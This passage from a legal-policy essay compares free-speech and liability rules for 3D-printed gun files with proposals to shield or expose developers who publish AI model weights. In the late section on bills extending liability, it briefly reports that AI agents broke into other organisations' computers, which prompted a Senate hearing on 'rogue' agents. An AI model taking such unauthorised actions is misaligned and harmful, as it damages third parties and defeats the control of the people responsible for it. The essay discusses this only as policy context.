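A licensing rule for covered speech faces an additional obstacle, because judges are especially suspicious of any system that makes people get permission before they publish. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit struck down the encryption rules on this ground. Officials could refuse a license whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred the application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

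Fletcher compared these rules with the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in a 1965 film censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland*. A licensing system must decide within a short, fixed time and allow prompt review by a judge. The censor may also have to go to court and prove that it is entitled to suppress the speech, though judges disagree about whether this applies to every kind of license. The export controls that stopped Defense Distributed from publishing its gun files in 2013 had much the same defects as the encryption rules.

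The government can sometimes avoid these requirements in a true emergency. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Stewart wrote that the government would have to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Evidence that a model makes an attack more likely would probably not meet that standard, because the attack depends on what other people later decide to do. A legislature that wants to require a license to publish weights would therefore be wiser to include the safeguards from the start, with published technical criteria, a firm deadline and an appeal to a court. It could instead punish publication afterward, which is not normally a prior restraint, but a developer facing prison may be just as reluctant to publish.

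### Why a suit for damages is different

If the First Amendment does not cover weights, it gives their developer no defense against a ban or a claim for damages. If it does cover them, bans and damages claims still need separate analysis. The Third Circuit remarked that the First Amendment gives no "absolute protection" to manufacturers whose products cause damage because they run on defective code. That wording does not rule out some protection, and the older cases about printed instructions show where it might begin.

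Damages can burden speech too. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by people who fell ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court regarded the book as pure thought and expression, unlike an aeronautical chart, which it regarded as a product. In a 1987 case cited in *Universal v. Corley*, the Fifth Circuit threw out a damages award against a magazine that had described a dangerous sex act. Under these decisions, an author who explains something dangerous is safer from a damages claim than a company that sells a faulty tool. Whether weights are classified as a book or a tool would therefore matter to an injured plaintiff as well as to a regulator.

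But a damages suit does not require anyone to ask an official for permission, so the rules on prior restraint do not apply. It also concerns a particular injury and one developer's conduct, whereas a ban restricts every publisher in advance.

Much therefore depends on what the plaintiff says the developer did wrong. Suppose a stranger uses a published model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the patients sue and show that the developer skipped a routine test that would have revealed the danger. They are complaining about careless testing, and a developer can test its model without giving up any message it wants to convey. If they argue instead that publishing such a capable model is always negligent, a verdict in their favor would deter other developers from publishing such models at all. A judge who regarded weights as speech would have good reason to treat that claim more like a ban.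 If the patients also asked for an order to take the weights down, the judge would have to consider the limits on prior restraint after all.

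## What happened after the gun files spread

The Liberator files were downloaded more than 100,000 times in the first two days, so many people already had copies when Defense Distributed took the files offline in response to a letter from the State Department. Legal action delayed the company's later releases, but other people still published their own designs.

By February 2026, many publishers besides Defense Distributed were offering gun files. That month California sued two of them, the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, over websites that the state said offered more than 150 designs for guns and illegal accessories, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California sues websites that publish blueprints for 3D printer ghost guns*. Defense Distributed was not a defendant.

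### Counting printed guns

Download counts are a poor measure of how many guns exist. Many people probably downloaded the Liberator out of curiosity and never printed it, while one person with a printer can make dozens of guns from a single copy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) mentions a San Jose teenager caught with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom.

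Police recoveries are a better guide. Everytown collected records of nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities, 20 of which had tracked printed guns for five years. Police in those 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). The number in New York City rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. Newsday noted that American police seize tens of thousands of firearms a year, so printed guns are still a small share of the total.

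These counts include a printed gun only if police find it, recognize it and record it as printed, so some of the rise may come from better identification, though that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in four years. A gun recovered at a crime scene may also never have been fired. David Pucino of Giffords told reporters that printed guns were spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest and less where ordinary guns are easy to get. This suggests that many people print guns because they can't easily buy them.

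Larger figures in the news usually concern "ghost guns", meaning any guns without serial numbers. Some are printed, and others are built from kits of factory-made parts. According to a Justice Department report cited in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), police passed on about 1,600 privately made crime guns to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The report did not specify how many were printed, but most probably were not, at least in the early years. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a federal finding that the first privately made guns police recovered were typically pistols built from kits.

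Even the totals for ghost guns can be unreliable. The City of New York (2025) reported that its police recovered 150 in 2020, but *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) gives 10 for the same year, also from police data. The discrepancy may come from a change in definition or an error, but it greatly affects any claim about growth since 2020.

Individual raids can also be misleading. The sponsor of a California bill on 3D printers cited a Santa Rosa case in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. However, 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers. Those guns must originally have had serial numbers, so most of the guns seized probably came from factories.

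Police sometimes add parts to the total as well. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) describes an October 20 raid in Canterbury in which police seized over 300 "firearms, parts, and ammunition", including five working printed guns. In a national operation that week, New Zealand police seized 1,489 printed parts and 67 illegal firearms, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). These totals are hard to compare with American ones, but people in New Zealand are clearly printing guns.

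### Would it have happened without Defense Distributed?

Crimes with printed guns came long after the downloads. Hundreds of thousands of people had the Liberator files soon after 2013, yet seven years later police in 20 cities recovered only 32 printed guns of any design, so having a file was evidently not enough by itself to lead to a crime.

One obstacle to printing guns was that few people had 3D printers. ABC News cites an industry estimate that the number of 3D printers worldwide grew from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost only a few hundred dollars. The Liberator also fired only a single shot, which made it a poor weapon for most criminals. Until recently, anyone who wanted an untraceable gun could more easily order a kit and build a better one.

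Judge Jones noted in her 2016 dissent that other designers were active early. As printers became cheap, someone would almost certainly have published usable designs, whatever happened to Defense Distributed.

The company may still have made a difference. The Liberator brought printed guns worldwide publicity, and seeing one work may have persuaded others to try. An effective ban in 2013 might have delayed the later designs by some years and prevented some shootings in the meantime. But it would have had to stop designers in other countries too, and an American export rule doesn't apply to a file that a foreigner writes and posts abroad.

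### New Jersey and the company it could reach

States could not recall the files, so they took action against people they could identify. Defense Distributed was an obvious target because it had a name and address and could lose its business.

In a July 2018 letter threatening nuisance and negligence claims, New Jersey gave the company until August 1 to stop publishing gun files for use by the state's residents. The files were off the website by July 31, but the letter was not the only pressure, since Judge Lasnik suspended the federal approval that day. From August to November, the company took orders online and mailed the files on USB drives and memory cards.

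The claims in the letter would have been hard to win. New Jersey would have had to show that the company owed a duty or had created a nuisance, and then connect its files to harm in the state caused by strangers who chose to print guns and use them. The criminal law the legislature passed in November 2018 avoids those problems because distribution itself is the offense, even if nobody prints anything. The text quoted in the Third Circuit opinion covers anyone who distributes, by any means, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, a receiver, a magazine or another gun component. The recipient must be in New Jersey and not registered or licensed as a manufacturer.

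The law covers more kinds of file than the Commerce Department's 2020 rule, which leaves out files for making only a magazine. The law also bans unlicensed people from printing guns. A 2022 amendment raised the offense from third degree to the more serious second degree, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

The Third Circuit held that the phrase "may be used", though it sounds broad, gives ordinary people adequate notice of what is illegal. The ruling left open whether the First Amendment allows the ban. In April 2026 the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), so the law remains in force.

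Defense Distributed resumed publishing online in 2020, but with restrictions. It now screens site visitors and sends files to those it accepts by encrypted transfer. It excludes people outside the United States and people living in or visiting New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license. New Jersey's statute uses a slightly different test, based on registration or a license as a manufacturer under state law.

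The screening is the clearest result that any file law has produced. A state of nine million people got a Texas company to turn its residents away, without shutting the company down or cutting off customers elsewhere. An online publisher can therefore treat visitors differently based on where they live, and this company evidently finds the burden bearable.

The screening cannot control a file after the first transfer. A man in Newark can ask a friend in Philadelphia to download a design and email it to him. The friend would probably be breaking the law, though the company would not, and New Jersey is unlikely to find out. The man can also look for a website that doesn't screen anyone.

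### California's civil suits

California targeted such websites with a 2023 law that allows civil actions against anyone who knowingly distributes "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in the state, except to recipients such as federally licensed manufacturers, members of the armed forces and police agencies. The state attorney general, a county's lawyers or a city attorney can seek financial penalties and a court order to stop the distribution. As in New Jersey, they don't have to trace a file to a shooting.

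The legislature widened the law in 2025 to cover more kinds of files and parts. It also made it a crime to knowingly or willfully cause or aid the illegal manufacture of guns. A related civil rule also covers people who recklessly promote or facilitate such manufacture, so a publisher could be liable for ignoring an obvious risk even if it did not want anyone to break the law. The Supreme Court, by contrast, required intent in Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers.

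The first big test is the California Attorney General's case against Gatalog and CTRLPew, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*. The suit also names three individuals, one of whom goes by "Ivan The Troll". According to the City of San Francisco, whose city attorney joined the suit, Gatalog offers its files without restriction and encourages users to defy gun laws. If the state can prove that encouragement, it will have the evidence of active help that Mexico's case lacked. CTRLPew sought a temporary order in Florida to block California's law but did not get one.

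The suit targets publishers that came after Defense Distributed, whereas the 2013 letter went only to that company. But a lawsuit still requires finding someone to sue. A site run anonymously from abroad can ignore a San Francisco judge, and a win against Gatalog would not delete the files its users have already saved.

General-purpose hosts are harder to hold liable. California's law applies only to someone who knowingly "causes to be distributed" a gun file, and a large file-sharing service may not know what a particular upload contains. A 1996 federal law, the Communications Decency Act, also generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Defense Distributed invoked that law against New Jersey but did not pursue the argument on appeal. The law would probably protect a neutral host more than a site that picks gun designs and promotes them.

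Other states have also acted against printed guns, including Delaware and Washington, according to Everytown Law. In April 2026, New York legislators were considering a bill that would make it a crime to distribute gun files to unlicensed people or to possess the files intending to use them illegally.

### From the file to the printer

A gun file is harmless without a printer, and a few companies make most of the printers that hobbyists buy. In 2025 Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to a Chinese manufacturer asking it to install software that would block gun printing. New York and California have since passed laws requiring such software, though neither requirement is in effect. Export officials similarly shifted their attention from model weights to the chips that run them.

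The software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject anything too similar. New York's law, signed in May 2026, requires a panel of experts to write standards for it. 3D printers would not need the software until 2029, or later if the panel decides it is not yet feasible.

California's version became weaker as it moved through the legislature. In June 2026, the bill would have made it illegal, starting in December 2029, to sell most printers without blocking software, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It would also have made it a crime to disable the software to make guns. According to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, amendments in August replaced the fixed deadlines with a condition that ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, first publish a standard for blocking software.

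Governor Newsom signed that version on September 26. It drops the proposed crime of disabling the software. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice will check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether the standard exists. If it does, the department has two years to write rules. If ASTM has not published the standard by July 1, 2029, the department may stop checking, and the requirement may never take effect.

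The legislature also had to loosen California's own restriction on gun files. People who build filters need gun files for testing, so the legislature exempted them from liability for sharing files for that purpose.

A company that sells shape-recognition software told ABC News that the technology was ready. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, predicted that "it's not going to work", even though his association supports both states' legislation. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, objects that many gun parts have the same shape as ordinary ones. His example is a hand drill, which looks somewhat like a weapon. If a filter lets drills through, gun designers can disguise their parts as drills, but a stricter filter would get in the way of people printing real drills.

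Even a perfect filter would take years to have much effect, because California's law exempts printers that people already own (Morales, 2026, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*). Millions of machines without the software would remain in use, and people could buy more in states that don't require it.

### Going after the users

The oldest approach is to punish the person who prints the gun. New Jersey and California require a license to print one. In New Zealand, the man arrested in the Canterbury raid is charged with possessing a digital blueprint with intent to manufacture illegally, so police there can act before a suspect has finished a weapon.

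Rules about users apply no matter where a file came from, so the spread of copies doesn't undermine them. But violations are hard to detect, because people print guns at home and police tend to discover it while investigating something else. In one of the California cases that Everytown described to legislators, detectives investigating drugs and identity theft found printed guns in a San Francisco home. A careful hobbyist with one illegal gun may never attract attention.

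### Evidence that any of this reduced harm

Ghost-gun recoveries have fallen in both California and New York City. *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026) quotes state figures showing that California's recoveries fell 17 percent in 2025 and have fallen 37 percent since 2021. New York City police seized 199 ghost guns in 2026 up to August 10, down from 304 in the same period of 2024 but slightly more than in 2025.

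Laws against distributing gun files probably explain little of the decline. California's decline is measured from 2021, two years before the state created liability for distributing files, and both totals combine printed guns with guns made from kits. A drop in kit guns is the likelier explanation. Smoking Gun reports that Polymer80, once the largest seller of ghost-gun kits, closed in 2024 after a wave of lawsuits, new state laws and the federal rule that treats many kits as firearms. New York police attribute their city's decline to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and manufacturers, and laws on shipments, but say printed guns are still increasing there.

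The contrast makes sense because a kit is a physical product that somebody has to manufacture, advertise and mail, so closing a large seller removes much of the supply. When a website closes, everyone who has already downloaded its files still has them. Pressure on kit sellers may even have led some of their customers to print guns instead, which would fit the timing, though the figures here don't separate those customers from people who would have printed a gun anyway.

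New Jersey's law is especially hard to evaluate. Everytown's figures begin in 2020, more than a year after the law passed, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison. The company's screening is evidence of reduced access from one source, but it is unknown whether fewer people in New Jersey ended up with printed guns.

Gun-rights groups argue that such laws burden the wrong people. Objecting to California's printer bill, the California Rifle & Pistol Association predicted that skilled users would alter files or switch to open-source software, and that criminals would buy printers in other states. It said schools, small businesses and hobbyists would pay more for printers that sometimes blocked harmless jobs. Several aerospace companies and a printer retailer also opposed the bill. The final law exempts printers used only for film and theater props and leaves any other exceptions to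 future regulations.

File laws draw a similar complaint. Federal law generally lets people who may own a gun make one for themselves, but someone who would be a lawful hobbyist in Pennsylvania cannot get the same design from Defense Distributed after moving to New Jersey. An engineer who wants to study the file without printing it also cannot get it.

The burden on these people is real, but the other half of the argument wrongly assumes that everyone who wants a printed gun is determined. Everytown's list of California cases includes several teenagers, and an extra obstacle might stop a curious 15-year-old who would give up after one failed search. It would be much less likely to stop a man who prints guns for sale, because he needs to find a working file only once.

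## Proposals to shield AI developers, compared with the gun statute

PLCAA has become a model for protecting other industries. In April 2026 Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Harriet Hageman, both Republicans, introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act, which would block most climate suits against energy companies and end those already in court. The law professor Linda Mullenix says the bill's findings mirror PLCAA's. Legal Theory Blog summarizes her study of immunity statutes in *Mullenix on Industrywide Legislative Liability Immunity* (2026).

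The main proposals to shield AI developers borrow less from the gun statute. Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect the largest developers from suits over certain disasters. The federal RISE Act, *S. 2081* (2025), would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor relies on an AI model that makes a mistake. Policy researcher Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers who submit to private audits from suits over their users' misuse.

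| | PLCAA | SB 3444 | RISE Act | Ball's safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets protection** | Licensed gun makers, importers and dealers; ammunition sellers; trade associations | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or over $100 million of computing | AI developers | Frontier developers that opt in and earn certification |
| **Which harms** | Harm of any size from criminal or unlawful misuse | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes | Errors when a professional uses AI to serve a client | Harm from misuse of a model by others |
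| **What they must do in return** | Hold a federal license, if they deal in guns | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report | Publish documentation and keep it current | Meet a private body's standards and pass yearly audits |
| **What exceptions remain** | Six, including knowing violations of sales and marketing laws | Intentional or reckless harm | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence |
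| **Effect on state law** | Overrides it unless an exception applies | Changes Illinois law only; lapses if overlapping federal rules appear | Overrides it for covered claims | Depends on who enacts it; Ball prefers Congress |

### Illinois: a shield for the largest disasters

Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with help from a frontier model and releases the agent in a Chicago train station. SB 3444 would protect a developer that had merely been careless if the attack killed or seriously injured 100 people, but if it injured 99, the victims could still sue under ordinary tort law. PLCAA has no such threshold and protects a gun maker however many people a criminal shoots.

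The bill also covers only disasters caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack on a hospital in which a hacker directs a model step by step fits neither category, so the bill would not protect the developer if the patients sued.

Protecting companies from the largest claims makes some sense, because those claims could bankrupt them and may be uninsurable. But they also arise from the harms that the public most needs developers to prevent, and the fear of bankruptcy is a strong reason to be careful.

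In return, a developer must publish a protocol for testing its models and managing their risks, follow it before release, and publish a summary of the results. The bill sets no standard for how hard the tests must be and does not forbid releasing a model that does badly on them. The developer may redact trade secrets. A developer also complies if it has a similar protocol and either accepts the European Union's safety requirements or lets a federal agency evaluate its models.

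SB 3444 has no separate rule for published weights. The protocol must address risks from a model's "use and distribution", which seems broad enough to include posting the model for download. But a developer need not describe how it will monitor for harm unless it deploys the model itself, or how it secures weights once they are released. A company that posts its weights and runs no service would therefore get the same immunity as a closed competitor while having to promise less. A university lab that publishes a small model would get no protection, though it might worry more than OpenAI would about the cost of a single lawsuit.

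The bill is less generous than PLCAA in one respect, because it leaves developers liable for reckless conduct. Congress dropped a similar exception from the gun statute. If a company published a model's weights after its own tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a jury might well find that reckless.

OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this support as a shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that such laws reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned legislators against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements".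 SB 3444 would do little to prevent one, because it could not stop Indiana's legislature or courts from imposing liability under Indiana law.

SB 3444 never left committee. After its deadline was extended three times, the state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026)). On July 6 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to report on their models' risks (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)) and, starting in 2028, to have yearly audits by outside firms (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). State officials will enforce the law, and private people cannot sue under it. Illinois will get disclosures much like those in SB 3444, plus the audits, without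 giving developers the immunity that bill offered.

### The RISE Act: a shield for professional errors

A doctor asks an AI model to check a prescription, the model misses a dangerous drug interaction, and the patient is hurt. Under the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, the patient could not sue the developer if it had published the required documents. The bill would not protect the doctor.

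The developer would have to release a model card describing the model's training data, testing and limitations, and a specification of how the model is supposed to behave. It would also have to warn professionals about known failures and update the documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new one. If it missed an update and a patient was later injured as a result, the patient could sue. PLCAA imposes no comparable duty on a gun maker that learns of a danger.

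The doctor in this example has not misused anything, so the RISE Act has little to do with the kind of harm PLCAA covers. A criminal who downloads a model is not a professional serving a client, so his victims could still sue the developer.

The bill's terms for immunity do not distinguish between open and closed models. A developer that had published its weights could keep its documents current by editing a web page, though it could not change other people's copies of the model. But a clinic running an old copy from another website might never see a warning added there. If a hospital had retrained the model before the error, the two sides would probably also dispute whether the error came from the developer's product.

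The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Ball's exchange of audits for immunity

Of the three proposals, Ball's safe harbor is the closest to PLCAA in the harms it covers, because it applies to misuse by other people however large the damage. He compares AI to electricity and telephone networks. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot make the phone company pay, and Ball thinks this is right because such a basic technology has too many uses for its provider to answer for them all. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the seller were liable for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody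 would sell the water for long.

The comparison with utilities has some merit, but Ball notes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. He would therefore attach conditions to the protection. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards, and developers could choose one to certify them and audit them every year. A developer that broke the rules would lose its protection.

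If private regulators compete for clients, AI companies could choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a regulator's license for negligence, which would strip immunity from every company that regulator had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a regulator that also certified careless ones. The threat of revocation is less credible if one regulator certifies most of the industry, because officials might hesitate to expose all its clients to liability at once.

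Ball also describes a weaker version in which full protection stops at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, courts might presume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise, or the developer might have no protection. SB 3444 would do the reverse, shielding developers only from the largest claims.

He has no firm answer for published weights. He acknowledges that developers who publish them usually cannot monitor users or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place. He suggests that open models might have their own standards, perhaps from a private body devoted to them. A statute would also have to specify what happens if a developer loses its certification after publishing. Basing immunity on certification at the time of release could let a company keep it for a model that later proves dangerous, while basing it on certification at the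 time of the harm could make the company liable for a model it can no longer withdraw.

The proposal depends on developers fearing lawsuits. A company that expects judges to dismiss misuse claims anyway, as they usually did for gun makers, has little reason to pay for audits to avoid such claims. Justice Sotomayor made the same point about internet providers in the *Cox* case.

### The case for protecting open developers

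In one respect, an open-weight developer has a better case for immunity than a gun maker. A gun maker is paid for every pistol and can raise the price to cover the cost of lawsuits, as the Indiana Supreme Court observed in Gary's case. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from a download, but each download adds to the number of people who might misuse the model. Unlike a closed developer, it cannot monitor these users or cut them off.

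Ball argues that this would make any liability rule close to strict liability for open models. A developer can always protect a closed model better than an open one, so a plaintiff could always argue that the careful choice was to keep the weights private. Plaintiffs would make this argument, but they would not necessarily win. Courts do not treat every convertible as defective just because a steel roof is safer in a crash than a canvas one. They consider what people would lose without the product, and open models have benefits that closed ones cannot fully provide.

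Even so, some developers might stop publishing because they could not predict jury verdicts. Researchers and hospitals that need to keep patient records in-house would then have fewer models to choose from. Chinese developers, who are harder to reach through American courts, could keep publishing. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to weights without offering an alternative pushes people toward informal channels and foreign suppliers, with less oversight. His evidence comes mostly from smuggled chips and employees who use banned AI tools at work, so it supports the argument about lawsuits only indirectly.

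The reply is that immunity removes a reason for care when care can do the most good. A company that cannot recall its weights has to find the danger before release, but testing costs money and delays the launch. If victims can never sue, a developer that skips the tests saves that money and bears none of the resulting loss. Ordinary negligence law also makes developers pay only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented, not for every crime committed with their models.

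The public gets much of the benefit of an open model while the developer bears the legal risk, which is a good argument for giving open developers some help. But immunity helps developers by leaving victims to bear the losses, and those victims may have gained no more from the model than anyone else.

A liability shield can also vary with how dangerous a model is. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed tiered shields for open-source AI. A tiered law could give nearly complete protection to the developer of a small translation model, but none to the developer of a model that can break into a power company's network, unless outsiders had tested it first. This would protect most open developers, whose models pose little risk, without excusing carelessness that could be catastrophic. However, someone would have to assign models to tiers and account for how users could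 modify them, because a developer should not get a safer tier for safeguards that users can easily remove.

### What an industry should give for immunity

Mullenix thinks only some industrywide shields are legitimate. She calls PLCAA "unprincipled" because it protects an industry from responsibility without giving society a benefit in return, and she wants Congress to repeal it. PLCAA's supporters would answer, as they did in 2005, that it protects the supply of guns and that the industry is already regulated.

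The 1986 law on childhood vaccines, by contrast, combined limits on lawsuits with a compensation program. Congress passed it after lawsuits had made it hard for manufacturers to get insurance and several had stopped making vaccines. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents funds the program. A family whose child is injured brings a claim against the government and has to connect the injury to the vaccine, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about 85 percent of the program's compensation money and roughly half of what tort litigation awards, with the rest going to lawyers and administrative costs.

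A shooting victim whose suit PLCAA bars gets nothing comparable. Safety oversight also differs, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, while Congress has barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns.

None of the AI shields in the table would set up a compensation fund either. The public would get documents under SB 3444 and the RISE Act, and audits under Ball's proposal. These could prevent some injuries, but someone injured with the help of a certified developer's model would be no better off than a shooting victim under PLCAA.

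A fund for AI misuse would be harder to run than one for vaccines. A doctor's records show which vaccine a child received, but an investigator may never learn which model a criminal used. A free download also has no price to tax, although Congress could instead put a levy on AI chips or very large training runs. And because a fund pays whether or not the developer was careful, it would need to come with strong safety rules or higher charges for developers that take more risks. These problems are reasons to change the terms of the exchange, but they don't justify giving developers immunity without requiring anything in return.

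### Europe's exemption for free software

The European Union protects some open developers by exempting them from its 2024 product liability directive. The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries and certain other losses that their defective products cause, even if nobody proves they were careless, and it treats software as a product. It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity", so a student who posts a model as a hobby is exempt.

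The exemption does not cover a supplier acting commercially, which includes charging a price or collecting personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid computing service could have trouble showing that it is not acting commercially. Many open-weight models may also fail to qualify as free and open-source software. The directive describes this as software that has openly shared source code and that users may freely modify and redistribute, but developers often keep their training code private, and some of their licenses restrict use.

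The exemption also does not cover a business that builds an exempt model into something it sells, so that business is liable for defects in the model. Gomes similarly expects product liability to fall on companies that deploy modified models, and notes that this does not address people who misuse them without any business purpose.

SB 3444 would protect only the largest developers, while the European exemption mainly helps hobbyists, universities and charities. Under the European directive, the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, whereas PLCAA's exception for defective guns treats the shooter's crime as the sole proximate cause. The victim in Europe must still prove that the product was defective, and a model is not defective merely because someone used it to commit a crime.

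The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so courts have yet to decide how the exemption applies to model weights.

### Bills that would extend liability

Other proposals would make AI developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability law for AI. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

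The AI LEAD Act's treatment of published weights depends partly on who counts as a developer. The U.S. Senate text includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI product, so someone who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards could be liable as a developer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes a Senate bill that goes further and would treat a business that intentionally misuses an AI product as the product's developer. Such rules put responsibility on the person who did the most harm, but that person may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The victim will then want to know whether the original developer is still liable.

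A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party had substantially altered it. That could excuse an open-weight developer whenever someone retrained its model. But the institute's summary of the bill adds that the alteration must be unforeseeable. Users routinely remove safeguards from open models, so a developer could hardly call their removal unforeseeable. Under that version, most open-weight developers would remain responsible for any defects in their models. Another of the institute's model bills would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm.

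In September 2026, senators debated liability again after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Hawley announced a bill that would make companies liable for designing AI recklessly and users liable for deploying it recklessly. It would also apply criminal hacking penalties to companies or users who deploy agents to commit crimes, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). On October 1, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, had introduced the bill.

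At a hearing on September 30, Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That describes strict liability, which the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged the senators to adopt. Hawley's plan is milder because it requires recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. The plan would help victims if it added a federal claim to their existing state claims, but it could leave them worse off if it replaced state negligence claims. Publishing weights with weak safeguards might count as reckless design, but the plan mainly targets agents that hack into computers.

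Another group of senators was discussing a legal duty for AI developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking those steps. The senators called this a "duty of care", but the term has a slightly different meaning in tort law, where the duty lets an injured person sue. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. For open weights, that power could matter more than any liability rule because officials could use it before anyone had a copy.

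On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan on catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hospital patients hurt by a stranger's use of a downloaded model are third parties in the ordinary sense, though the draft mainly addresses harm by AI agents.

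### Arnold's strict liability with a safe harbor

Mackenzie Arnold's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) starts from the opposite position to Ball's, recommending that AI developers be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 3444 would shield developers from suits over the same kinds of weapons. Arnold argues that courts may otherwise treat the attacker's crime as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability, leaving victims with a claim only against someone who cannot pay. Because Arnold's proposal covers only a few extreme harms, it avoids much of Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability for every misuse.

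Arnold also asked Congress to consider strict liability for crimes committed with stolen weights, but saw a problem if the law covered only theft. A company would be liable if thieves took its model and someone used it in an attack, but not if it had published the weights. It could therefore avoid both the liability and the ongoing burden of guarding the model by posting the weights online. Criminals could then get the model without stealing it, and their victims would lose the claim that the law was meant to give them.

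Like the similar incentive in the AI export rule of January 2025, this one would seldom persuade a company to give away its best model. A company would be more tempted to give away an older model that earns little but still needs guarding.

Arnold suggests considering strict liability for both stolen and published weights, and letting developers apply for a safe harbor. Congress could instead limit strict liability to the largest developers, exempting smaller open-source projects. A safe harbor would be worth more under Arnold's system than under Ball's, because a developer without one would face strict liability rather than a negligence claim it might well defeat. The government could therefore ask for more in return, such as outside testing before release.

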